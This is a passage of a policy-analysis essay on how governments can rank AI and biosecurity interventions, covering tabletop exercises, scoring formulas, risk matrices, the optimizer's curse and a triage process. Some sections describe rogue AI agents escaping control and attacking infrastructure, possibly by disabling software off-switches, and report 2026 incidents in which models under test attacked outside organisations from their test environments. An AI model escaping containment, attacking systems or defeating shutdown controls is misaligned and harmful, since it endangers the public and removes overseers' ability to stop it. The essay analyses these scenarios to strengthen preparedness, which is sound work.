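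After Crimson Contagion, the White House pointed to an executive order on better flu vaccines as its response. The order did not settle who was in charge or where masks would come from. Covid-19 exposed both problems a few months later, along with the hospital shortages and disputes between federal and state leaders that Dark Winter's players had faced 18 years earlier. Five months was very little time to rebuild a supply of masks, but the warning about federal-state disputes dated back to Dark Winter.

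Covid-19 confirmed only part of the Clade X exercise. The public health system was as weak as the exercise suggested, but companies produced working vaccines in less than a year, whereas the players still had none after 20 months. The real vaccines came from research that began long before the exercise.

NTI's exercise took place during the pandemic, so Covid-19 could not independently confirm its findings. One of its recommendations did lead to a new international organisation to reduce the risks of biotechnology, which opened in 2024 and concentrates on screening DNA orders. NTI was already developing the idea and led the work to set it up. Whether the organiser has a proposal and the means to carry it out probably predicts action better than the quality of the exercise does.

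Action may not last either. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at a US national laboratory where participants described a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in biosecurity over nearly 30 years. The government had recently stood down several biosecurity bodies, including the White House's coordinating function.

### AI crises

Intelligence Rising, an AI exercise that began in 2018, has teams play governments and AI companies competing to build radically more powerful systems. Over more than 40 games, the facilitators saw players repeatedly negotiate international agreements and then struggle to make them hold. Weak cybersecurity was another recurring problem, because a team that invested heavily in a lead could lose it to theft. Ranking a treaty as if it took full effect the day it was signed therefore probably places it too high.

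RAND runs shorter exercises in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers. Girven, a RAND researcher, reported 52 runs across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now lists hundreds of simulations. Each run Girven reported took roughly 27 player hours, so officials could find time to test a shortlist this way, but not a list of 800 mitigations, although one scenario can test several at once.

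*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario with 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading worldwide.

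Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were in use or which were most vulnerable, and they had no arrangement with the manufacturers, some of which were foreign. Some players thought that off-switches would need to be physically built in, because an attacker who controlled a machine might disable a software switch. Lists of AI safeguards often include an emergency off-switch, but these players could not have used one without an inventory of the systems, agreements with manufacturers and suitable hardware.

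The players also lacked a response plan and a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly. Their preferred response depended on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for conflict, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to contain it. They looked for "no-regret" options that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. Another was isolating data centres, though this could be very costly if the suspicion proved wrong.

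A related exercise used a scenario in which AI makes biological attacks easier. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists the capabilities proposed afterwards, including better biological surveillance and ways to monitor the spread of dangerous AI.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 serving senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals use a fictional, government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, an equally capable rival model appears that anyone can download, and the government loses most of its influence over the situation.

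| What the officials needed | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for a national crisis | They spent time debating whether they were in one |
| Their own experts to test AI models | They relied on the developer's account of its own product |
| A review of weaknesses in infrastructure | They could not decide what to protect first |
| A duty on developers to share information | They knew only what the developer chose to tell them |
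| International arrangements that start quickly | Negotiations were too slow for the crisis |

The second turn resembles the middle column of the regret table. Any measure that relied on pressuring a national developer lost most of its value, while defending infrastructure still helped. In the first turn, the government was reluctant to act against the developer because it had invested in the company, and acting meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. An analyst who scored "government powers over AI companies" would easily miss that reluctance.

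Other governments have held exercises too. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise that the think tank ran in spring 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The report recommends that governments assess the most challenging scenarios immediately. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, describes members of the US House of Representatives weighing responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Companies are also preparing for a possible public revolt, according to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

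### The incidents of summer 2026

In summer 2026, models that AI companies were testing attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and government websites in Australia and the United States. The attacks were an unintended real-world stress test. In the opinion article *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue that they exposed a gap in AI policy, because the harm came from models that the companies had not released to the public.

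Two common assumptions failed. One was that the risk to outsiders begins when a company releases a model. The other was that a test environment keeps whatever happens inside it away from everyone else. Neither assumption was universal. California's SB 53, for example, already required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But many popular safeguards depend on one assumption or the other:

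| Safeguard | Assumption at risk | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit before release | Nothing serious happens earlier | Audit before risky internal tests as well |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The test itself is safe | Check the test environment and monitor the test |
| Incident reporting | Incidents involve products in use | Include incidents during development |
| Protecting model files from theft | The threat comes from outside the company | Also limit what the model can reach |

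Risk assessments and audits "before release" were among the measures experts favoured most in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The incidents show that an audit's timing matters, since one that begins a week before launch may be months too late, but they do not show that the experts were wrong to favour audits.

Mengesha had found part of the gap on paper several months earlier, arguing that companies' safety policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed and lack explicit responses for cases such as a model that escapes its developer's control without becoming much more powerful. Mengesha proposed a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action and what they would do. A public authority could then look for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies may resist because vague plans leave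 them more freedom, but the registry would give red teams specific plans to test.

The incidents increased support for controls on development itself. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. They also discuss a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to pace capabilities until there are adequate control methods. Amodei later proposed laws that would put outside evaluators inside companies and let governments block risky training.

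But support for a proposal after a failure is weak evidence that it would work. The incidents revealed faults in how companies tested models, and better monitoring and isolation might have prevented these particular attacks at much lower cost than slowing development. MacCarthy and Beier reply that no test environment is certain to contain a sufficiently capable model. That is a reason to want more than one safeguard, but it doesn't establish which should come next.

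### Scenarios that decide the findings

Researchers have compared premortems with other methods in experiments, but tabletop exercises rarely have a control group. Nobody knows, therefore, whether a day of role-play finds more faults than the same experts would find by reading the plan. Repeating an exercise helps, and the four Robot Insurgency runs produced similar requests. But all four used nearly the same scenario, and RAND staff wrote it, ran the sessions and decided what the key issues were.

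Designers can build a finding into the scenario. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI, so it is unsurprising that players asked for ways to analyse and stop rogue AI. Shamir and colleagues wrote the second turn so that the government would lose its influence over developers. The players' unscripted behaviour was more informative. For example, they lost time arguing over whether the attacks amounted to a crisis.

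Dark Winter depended heavily on its designers' assumption that each person with smallpox would at first infect ten others. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, found that the average in historical outbreaks was below two. With a lower figure, the exercise would still have shown a need for more vaccine, but the players might not have lost control so quickly.

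A vivid story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that they then rated the victory they had imagined as more likely. Officials who spend a day in a simulated fight against smallpox or rogue robots may leave with the same bias and neglect duller but more probable dangers such as fraud.

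Rehearsing even a likely scenario can draw attention away from others. Britain reasonably chose a flu pandemic for Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials can reduce this risk by changing the scenario between runs and asking someone with no stake in the plan to write it.

Exercises are better at showing that an intervention fails than that it works. One realistic scenario in which officials cannot find the off-switch is enough to reveal a gap, but no number of successful exercises can rule one out. If a safeguard would fail in 5% of plausible futures, ten scenarios chosen at random have about a 60% chance of including none of those failures. An intelligent attacker makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the safeguard fails.

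An exercise can make an intervention look weaker than it is. RAND's players had two hours and no preparation, and a trained emergency team might have known about a list of vulnerable systems that the players were unaware of. Before dropping an intervention from a shortlist, an official should ask the responsible agency whether such a list exists.

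## How far can a ranking be trusted once the scores are in?

Surveys, forecasts and exercises can leave an official with several scores for each intervention. To get one ranked list, the official has to combine them, usually by adding or multiplying, and the choice of formula can decide which intervention comes first. In this invented example, officials have scored three interventions out of 10 on two criteria:

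| Intervention | Effect | Chance of adoption | Average, equal weights | Average, 70% weight on effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI developers | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 27 |
| Staff training | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 40 |
| Incident reporting | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 42 |

Training comes first with equal weights, licences come first when effect gets 70% of the weight, and incident reporting comes first when the scores are multiplied. With weighted averages, training leads until effect has about 57% of the weight, incident reporting leads between 57% and 60%, and licences lead above that. Anyone who publishes a weighted ranking can also publish these thresholds, so readers with different priorities can see whether the order would change for them.

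Adding scores also lets a strength make up for a fatal weakness. A treaty that scored 10 for effect and 0 for chance of adoption would average 5 with equal weights, although it would prevent no harm. Multiplying the two scores would give zero, which makes sense because an intervention's expected effect is its effect if adopted times its chance of adoption. Adding makes sense for separate benefits, such as the value of lives saved and of fraud prevented.

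A third approach is to set conditions instead of calculating a total. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) counts the scenarios in which a capability passes several tests at once, so a high score on one test can't make up for failing another.

### Multiplying opinions

Multiplying scores is meaningful only if the scores measure quantities. The ratings that O'Brien and colleagues multiplied run from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". These ratings put the answers in order, but a 4 does not necessarily mean twice as much as a 2. Wolters Kluwer, an information services company, makes the same point about temperature, noting that 70 degrees is not twice as hot as 35.

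The choice of 1 to 5 is also arbitrary. Schuett and colleagues coded the same five answers from −2 to +2, and with that coding, two negative ratings would multiply to a positive score. Research on the mathematics of how neural networks are optimised came last of the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked, but it would score −1.00 × −0.67 = 0.67. That would put it above access control, which came 44th and would score 1.75 × −0.25 = −0.44.

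Nobody would choose that coding for answers that will be multiplied together. A more sensible change, coding the answers from 0 to 4, leaves the top ten areas in the same order. The product is therefore a reasonable way to separate areas that do well on both questions from those that do badly on both, but it can't show that an area scoring 20 is worth twice as much money as one scoring 10.

Ratings also tend to bunch. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. When most options have similar averages, an option's rank can change considerably if a few experts change their ratings by one point.

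### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and harm along the other. Analysts place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or number gives the risk's priority. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which uses a matrix to compare threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences.

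The risk analyst Tony Cox published an influential critique of these matrices in 2008, with four main objections:

- **Poor resolution.** A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.
- **Errors.** It can give a smaller risk the higher rating.
- **Ambiguity.** Two people can put the same risk in different cells because they understand the categories differently.
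- **Poor use of money.** The rating does not show how much anyone could reduce the risk, or at what cost.

A simple matrix with invented risks shows the first two problems. Suppose "likely" means an annual chance of at least 10% and "severe" means harm of at least £1 billion. A risk rates low if it is neither likely nor severe, and medium if it is only one of the two.

| Risk | Annual chance | Harm | Expected annual loss | Rating |
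|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | £900 million | £81 million | Low |
| B | 1% | £1 billion | £10 million | Medium |
| C | 9% | £50 billion | £4.5 billion | Medium |

Risk A is eight times as large as risk B but gets a lower rating. Risks B and C get the same rating, although C is 450 times as large as B.

Risk matrices do worst when the most harmful risks are also the least likely. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox showed that in such cases a random ranking can be better than the matrix's. AI risks partly fit this pattern, because AI-enabled fraud happens every day and an AI-enabled pandemic has never happened.

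More categories improve a matrix's resolution. The British register has five for likelihood, each covering chances about five times higher than the one before. A matrix is also less likely to mislead people who use it to choose a type of response instead of a strict order. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* does this for urgent risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, recommending assessment before deployment and preparations to intervene afterwards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults and argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. That would remove the problems caused by categories, but analysts would still have to estimate the quantities.

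### What a poor formula costs

Environmental economists have estimated how much good a funder loses by ranking with the wrong formula. Pannell and Gibson (2014), in *Testing metrics to prioritise environmental projects*, started with this one, which they treated as correct:

Score = value at stake × proportional improvement × adoption × chance of success × discount for delay ÷ cost

Pannell and Gibson based the values for each term on 129 real projects, mostly in Australia. In each run of their simulation, they generated 100 projects and spent a fixed budget on those with the best scores. They then spent the same budget using a flawed formula and compared the true benefits of the two selections. They repeated this 1,000 times for each formula and budget. The table gives the average share of benefits lost, with budgets expressed as a share of the cost of funding every project.

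| Ranking method | Budget of 2.5% | Budget of 10% | Budget of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 89% | 81% | 55% |
| Leave out value and cost | 71% | 57% | 25% |
| Leave out cost | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| Leave out value | 31% | 20% | 7% |
| Add weighted terms instead of multiplying | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| Leave out how much the project improves things | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| Add, and leave out both cost and improvement | 48% | 36% | 15% |
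| Correct formula, with 30% errors in the estimates of benefits | 13% | 10% | 1% |

The published version, *Environmental cost of using poor decision metrics to prioritize environmental projects* (2016), reports that losses reached 80% in some scenarios and were often 30% to 50% when common mistakes were combined. Losses are largest when money is short, because a funder who can afford only two or three projects is unlikely to pick the best ones by chance.

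Leaving a term out does the most damage when it varies a lot between projects. Omitting adoption caused a loss of at most 2%, because adoption was high in most of the real projects, averaging about 80%. When Pannell and Gibson lowered the average to 20% without changing the spread, the loss rose to as much as 20%. The chance of adoption probably varies much more among AI interventions, which range from a change in one company's policy to a global treaty. Ranking them on the assumption that everyone adopts and enforces them, as Uuk and colleagues asked their experts to do, could therefore cause a large loss.

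The blog Pannell Discussions describes an agency that mistakenly added scores for logical consistency and successful delivery to each project's ratio of benefits to costs, because someone with authority insisted on it. The added scores almost entirely determined the order of the small projects and had no effect on the order of the large ones.

Pannell and Gibson conclude that funders should usually fix a poor formula before paying for better information. When the formula was very poor, replacing high uncertainty with perfect information saved only 3% to 6% of the benefits. That is good advice for conservation, but it may not hold for AI. Their "high" uncertainty was an error of about 30% in each term, whereas in the dispute over the PASTEUR Act, estimates of how much lobbying raises a bill's chance of passing differed by a factor of 250. Their simulation also treated projects as independent,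 so it left out the overlaps that make a good portfolio different from a good ranked list.

### The optimizer's curse

Even with the right formula and unbiased scores, the top-ranked option will probably turn out worse than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem the optimizer's curse and proved that it occurs under very general conditions.

Suppose two interventions are equally good, and each score is independently as likely to be one point too high as one point too low. Each score is right on average, but the official will choose the intervention with the higher score. That score is one point too high if at least one of the two is too high, which happens 75% of the time. It is one point too low if both are too low, which happens 25% of the time. On average, the chosen score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points too high.

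The general proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, is short. Write V for an option's score and μ for its true value. Let *w* be the option with the highest score and *b* the option that is truly best. By definition, *w* scores at least as high as *b*, and its true value is no higher, so:

V(*w*) − μ(*w*) ≥ V(*b*) − μ(*b*)

The right-hand side averages zero because the scores are unbiased. The left-hand side, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value, must therefore average at least zero. That average is above zero whenever errors sometimes put the wrong option first.

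The overestimate depends on the number of options. If they are all equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the top score is the highest of *n* random draws. The table gives the expected overestimate in standard deviations of the error in each score. The last two figures come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a paper on the largest values in random samples.

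| Options compared | Expected overestimate of the top one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 40 | 2.16 |
| 831 | 3.19 |

If 40 interventions would each prevent £100 million of harm, and the scores had a standard error of £20 million, the top-scoring one would appear to prevent about £143 million. With all 831 mitigations in the MIT database, the figure would be about £164 million. A longer list is more likely to include an excellent intervention, but a large error is also more likely to put an ordinary one first.

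The curse is weaker when options differ in true value, as real ones do. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. They first reported an expected overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. An official who picked the top-scoring option would choose the best one 73% of the time. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every estimate relies on the same exaggerated chance of an epidemic, all the scores are too high, but the error doesn't favour any one option.

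The curse is easy to overlook. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's article. All but two evaluated policies with a method prone to the same kind of overestimate.

An option with an inflated score can still be a good choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of the result. If all the scores are equally reliable, the top option is still the best bet, but the official should expect less from it than its score suggests.

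When some scores are much less reliable than others, the intervention with the highest score may not be the best one. titotal's blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* simulated 15 well-studied interventions and 15 speculative ones. Both groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative group's scores were four times as large. Picking the highest score meant choosing a speculative intervention 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives.

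A list that mixes measures against AI-enabled fraud with measures against human extinction has this problem, because the errors in the second group are far larger. But the real differences between measures against extinction may also be larger, and titotal points out that the size of the errors matters only relative to those differences. So a funder can't assume that a speculative measure with a high score is overrated by the same amount as in the simulation.

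### Correcting for thin evidence

The usual correction is shrinkage, which means moving each score towards a prior, the value an analyst would have expected before seeing it. The less reliable the score, the further it moves:

Adjusted score = α × score + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1 ÷ (1 + error variance ÷ true variance)

In titotal's simulation, the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-studied interventions and 200 for the speculative ones. Squaring these to get the variances gives an α of 0.8 for the well-studied group and 0.2 for the speculative group, so with a prior of zero, a speculative intervention has to score four times as high as a well-studied one to rank equally. With this adjustment, titotal's rule gave the correct choice about 75% of the time.

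The same correction changes the top of O'Brien and colleagues' ranking. Predicting AI models' new abilities came first with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, based on three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Oversight of AI agents came fourth with 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.70, based on nine ratings for each. If one more expert had given predicting new abilities a 3 for importance, it would have dropped to a tie for fourth, behind oversight.

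For an average of several ratings, an analyst can treat the prior as a number of extra ratings at the field's average. Suppose the field averages 4.0 for importance and 3.7 for tractability, and the prior is worth four ratings:

| Area | Adjusted importance | Adjusted tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities | (3 × 5.00 + 4 × 4.0) ÷ 7 = 4.43 | (4 × 4.25 + 4 × 3.7) ÷ 8 = 3.98 | 17.6 |
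| Oversight of AI agents | (9 × 4.67 + 4 × 4.0) ÷ 13 = 4.46 | (9 × 4.22 + 4 × 3.7) ÷ 13 = 4.06 | 18.1 |

Oversight now ranks higher. This prior is only an illustration, and it is slightly high, because the averages across all 76 areas in the survey's full results are about 3.82 and 3.53. With those averages as the prior, predicting new abilities scores 16.8 and oversight scores 17.7, so the order still reverses. Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fall from second to eighth, because only three experts rated them. Detecting hidden capabilities, with 16 ratings on each question, rises from sixth to second.

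The weight given to the prior matters more than its exact value. With either pair of averages, oversight overtakes if the prior counts as two ratings but not if it counts as one. The right weight depends on how much experts disagree about each area relative to how much the areas really differ. O'Brien and colleagues published the amount of disagreement only for the 15 areas where it was highest or lowest. If individual ratings typically had a standard deviation of one point, the spread of the importance averages would justify counting the prior as about four ratings.

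Shrinkage has the drawback of holding back any area that few people have rated. Some of those areas may have few ratings because few people work on them, which can be a reason to fund them. The adjusted figures are therefore a better reason to ask ten more experts about predicting new abilities than to drop that area.

The correction is also harder outside a simulation, because nobody knows the true spread of effects or errors. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. Partly for this reason, GiveWell, which recommends charities by cost-effectiveness, does not explicitly correct for the optimiser's curse. It also believes that its close scrutiny of each charity already reduces the problem. It does discount some weak evidence heavily. For example, it multiplies the estimated income gain from treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because the estimate rests largely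 on one experiment. Applying both this discount and full shrinkage would correct for some of the same error twice.

### Reporting a range of ranks

A ranked list looks more certain than the scores behind it. Analysts can correct this by giving each option a range of possible ranks. *csranks* (2024), a guide to software for calculating such ranges, uses an international test of school mathematics as an example. The United Kingdom's true rank was between 7th and 23rd, with about 95% confidence, while Colombia was almost certainly 37th. Ranks were least certain in the middle of the table, where many countries had similar scores.

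To find the range, an analyst can start with a plausible range for each score and count how many options are clearly better or clearly worse. These figures are invented:

| Intervention | Harm prevented | Plausible range | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £80 million | £65–95 million | 1–2 |
| B | £65 million | £50–80 million | 1–3 |
| C | £50 million | £38–62 million | 2–3 |
| D | £20 million | £10–30 million | 4 |

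A is clearly better than C, because A's lowest plausible value is higher than C's highest. But B's range overlaps with both. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) shows that ranges like these settle the order of some pairs but not others. An analyst can use the ranges to group options into tiers, treating those in the same tier as tied, but here the boundary between tiers is partly a matter of judgement. D belongs in a lower tier. A, B and C could share the top tier, as long as the analyst also reports that A beats C.

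The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues includes ranges of this kind. Its experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% range 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competitive pressure between developers (12.0% to 21.6%). The ranges overlap, which is a reason not to give their order much weight. They show how much the averages might change with a different panel of similar experts, but not how wrong all the experts might be. Saeri and colleagues also warn that slightly different definitions of the harm levels could move a risk above or below 10%.

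For that second kind of uncertainty, the analyst must run a sensitivity test, changing the weights, the formula or the prior and recording how the ranks change. In the example at the start of this section, incident reporting never ranked below second under the three formulas, while training came last once and licences twice. An official who distrusted the weights might reasonably prefer incident reporting for that reason.

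### When agreement is not confirmation

Doing well under several methods is weaker evidence for an intervention if the methods could have made the same mistake. Suppose four methods have errors of equal size. Averaging their results halves the typical error if the errors are independent, but cuts it by only about 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In that case, the four methods together give as much information as roughly 1.2 independent ones.

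AI governance documents often share their sources. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) took its list of important safeguards for AI agents from a risk management profile published the same year. That profile's priorities were based partly on what was already a high priority in a sibling profile for general-purpose AI. The profile was also based on the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance supplied nearly a quarter of the entries in the MIT database. A safeguard that appears in all of these may therefore reflect the judgment of only one group.

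Borrowing a careful list saves work and does no harm if nobody counts the copies as independent support. Agreement between surveys is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues say their results corroborate the earlier survey by Schuett and colleagues, because respondents to both favoured tests for dangerous capabilities. The later survey asked a different question and mainly invited technical researchers, so their agreement adds some evidence. But its design drew on the earlier survey, and because its respondents were anonymous, nobody can check how many people answered both.

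Methods that look unrelated can share assumptions. A cost-effectiveness analysis may rely on an expert forecast for the share of risk an intervention would remove, and the experts may have based that forecast on a theory of change they all accept. If the theory is missing a step, all three will be wrong in the same direction. An analyst can check for this by noting where each number came from and recalculating the ranking without the most widely shared source.

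Agreement is more convincing when a method could easily have produced the opposite result. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, found no clear benefit from AI, although virologists and superforecasters had both expected one. Few AI safeguards have faced a comparable test, so most agreement about them is still between people's judgements.

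## What would a better triage process look like?

A government that wanted to rank its options could use an existing procedure. The fullest published example comes from Charity Entrepreneurship, whose estimate for the PASTEUR Act drew so much argument. In 2022 its researchers looked for the best new charities to start in health security, which they defined as anything that minimises the danger of acute public health events. Ambitious Impact and weeatquince describe how the researchers listed about 150 ideas for interventions and 30 for new technologies, and scored each for how likely they were to recommend it. They then studied the remaining ideas in successively deeper rounds. The organisation usually allows six months for this process.

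| Shortlisted idea | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Campaign for subscription payments for new antibiotics | Recommended |
| Campaign for academic guidelines to limit dual-use research, which could help people cause harm as well as prevent it | Recommended |
| Develop rapid tests and protective equipment | Very promising, but perhaps better for another organisation |
| Campaign for investment in important biosecurity technologies | Not recommended |
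| Campaign against deforestation, to stop diseases passing from animals to people | Not recommended |
| Model what drives resistance to antibiotics | Not recommended |

The researchers had little hard data, so they drew on many weak sources: global health statistics, records of past pandemics, case studies of similar projects, expert opinion, forecasts, cost-effectiveness estimates, theories of change, and their own experience of what makes a charity succeed. They favoured ideas that several of these supported. Their models covered 50 years. They also cared about lives beyond that, but thought lives saved within the period were the best available proxy. They reasoned that a few very large pandemics probably account for most expected deaths, and that a measure that saves many lives within 50 years should also help against the worst cases.

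They say they "somewhat missed" their target of finding ideas that would both reduce catastrophic risk and bring measurable health benefits. The research guidelines were justified mainly by preventing catastrophe, and the antibiotic payments mainly by near-term health benefits. An official can avoid this surprise by deciding at the start whether such a target is a requirement, which would have ruled out both ideas, or only a preference.

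Readers found a more serious gap concerning deliberate misuse. John Halstead cited Kevin Esvelt's argument that cheaper gene synthesis could put biological weapons within many more people's reach. Halstead thought this a much larger danger over the next 10 to 20 years than other biological risks. Weeatquince replied that the team had not looked into gene synthesis and might have missed something. Ben Stewart asked whether the model for dual-use research allowed for deliberate misuse. He wrote that when scientists recreated the horsepox virus, people worried more that somebody could use the same technique to make smallpox than that the virus would escape. A team member corrected Stewart's reading of another term in the model, but nobody answered his question about misuse.

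Stewart also wondered whether including misuse would have changed the verdict on ideas the team had rejected. That matters more than its effect on the recommended idea, because the founders of a new charity will re-examine a recommendation, but nobody has a reason to return to a rejected idea. Weeatquince thought the round had prioritised "fairly successfully", but conceded that this impression was not strong evidence.

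### A process for a government

The table adapts this approach for an official who has received 500 proposals. The numbers are illustrative, but researchers have done quick sorting on this scale before. A commenter on the Charity Entrepreneurship post pointed out that three researchers at Rethink Priorities screened about 300 ideas for reducing existential risk in roughly 100 hours, spending between a few minutes and an hour on each.

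| Stage | Suitable method | Proposals left | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Short standard form | 500 | 40 |
| Merging duplicates | AI grouping with human checks | 200 | 40 |
| Rejecting broken causal chains | Theory of change, half an hour each | 120 | 100 |
| Quick scoring into tiers | Four experts, ten minutes each per proposal | 30 | 80 |
| Deeper analysis | Cost-effectiveness estimates and conditional forecasts: 8 hours each, then 50 more for the best ten | 8 | 740 |
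| Stress tests | Premortems, and a tabletop exercise covering several measures | 6 | 280 |
| Joint selection | Comparison of whole packages | 3 or 4 | 60 |
| Publication | Reasons for every decision, with dates for review | | 80 |

The total is 1,420 hours, or about ten weeks for four people working full-time. More than half goes on the deeper analysis of 30 proposals. Studying all 500 as closely as the best ten would take 29,000 hours, about 20 times as long.

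A good intake form would spare officials much of the sorting. Each organisation would name its top choice, what it would cost, which body would have to act, and the most likely reason it would fail. A hospital association might write that the health regulator should make AI suppliers report faults within 72 hours, at a cost of £3 million a year to the regulator and perhaps £10 million to suppliers, and that this could fail because suppliers don't always know which hospitals run their models. An official could quickly see what to check. If the 721 organisations in the American consultation had each sent one of these forms, reading them at ten minutes each would have taken about three weeks instead of 20.

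Naming the actor saves readers from having to infer it. IFP had to use AI to work out which office each American recommendation was meant for. The Department of Commerce was the most common, at around 12%, and some recommendations mentioned no office. Asking how the idea could fail gets a short premortem from the person who knows it best. Submitters could still attach further ideas in order of preference, which keeps the advantages of a long list without making officials read all of it at once.

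An organisation might use its one choice tactically, naming a neglected idea because it expects others to request the one it values most. This does little harm, because officials want to know where a submission could make a difference, and an idea that 200 other groups have already requested doesn't need another advocate.

Officials should merge proposals carefully, because those with the same name can differ. IFP found requests under both basic science and infrastructure to fund the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers computing power, and an official could safely merge those. But an outside audit before a model's release differs from one before risky internal tests, as the attacks of summer 2026 showed. A workable rule is to merge two proposals only if the same body would do the same thing in the same circumstances. Officials should record the number of copies but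 not treat them as votes, since a trade association can easily get 40 members to send the same text.

Two analysts could independently check each proposal for broken causal chains and reject it only if both identify the same missing step. They would then tell the submitter what was missing and allow a week to repair it. Being lenient at this stage does little harm, because later stages can still filter out a bad proposal but can't recover a good one that was rejected by mistake.

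### How far to trust a quick score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well experts score proposals in ten minutes, and it is discouraging. The study aimed to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which first required measuring how much people agree. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, then another hour to discuss them in pairs.

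Baig and colleagues then checked one researcher's preference between two proposals against the scores of the two researchers in the other pair. The preference matched those scores 53% of the time before discussion, barely better than chance, and 49% of the time after it. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons. When the confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart out of five, agreement rose to about 80%.

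These were research proposals, and experts might find policies easier or harder to compare. But the pattern supports sorting proposals into tiers instead of a strict order, since other experts confirmed the large gaps but not the small ones. This is also why the team would keep 30 proposals after quick scoring, although it can study only ten in depth. Experts could remove the proposals they confidently place well below the rest and pass the doubtful ones on for a day's further study. Discussion is still worth the time, because some disagreements came from one person misreading the text.

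An official can test the scores by having a second panel score the same 120 proposals, which takes another 80 hours of work. If each panel picked 30 proposals at random, they would share seven or eight on average. If the real panels share only nine, the scores are little better than drawing lots. If they share 22, the official can rely on the scores much more, though both panels may still have the same blind spots.

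### When more study is worth paying for

Analysts could study 30 proposals indefinitely, but they can use the value of information to decide which questions to research. This is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve that decision. If no possible answer to a question would change the choice, the value is zero.

Suppose an official can afford one of two measures. Strengthening hospitals' computer systems would reliably prevent £60 million of harm. Licensing AI developers would have a 30% chance of preventing £120 million and a 70% chance of preventing £20 million, depending on whether companies evade it.

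Expected value of licensing = 0.3 × £120 million + 0.7 × £20 million = £50 million

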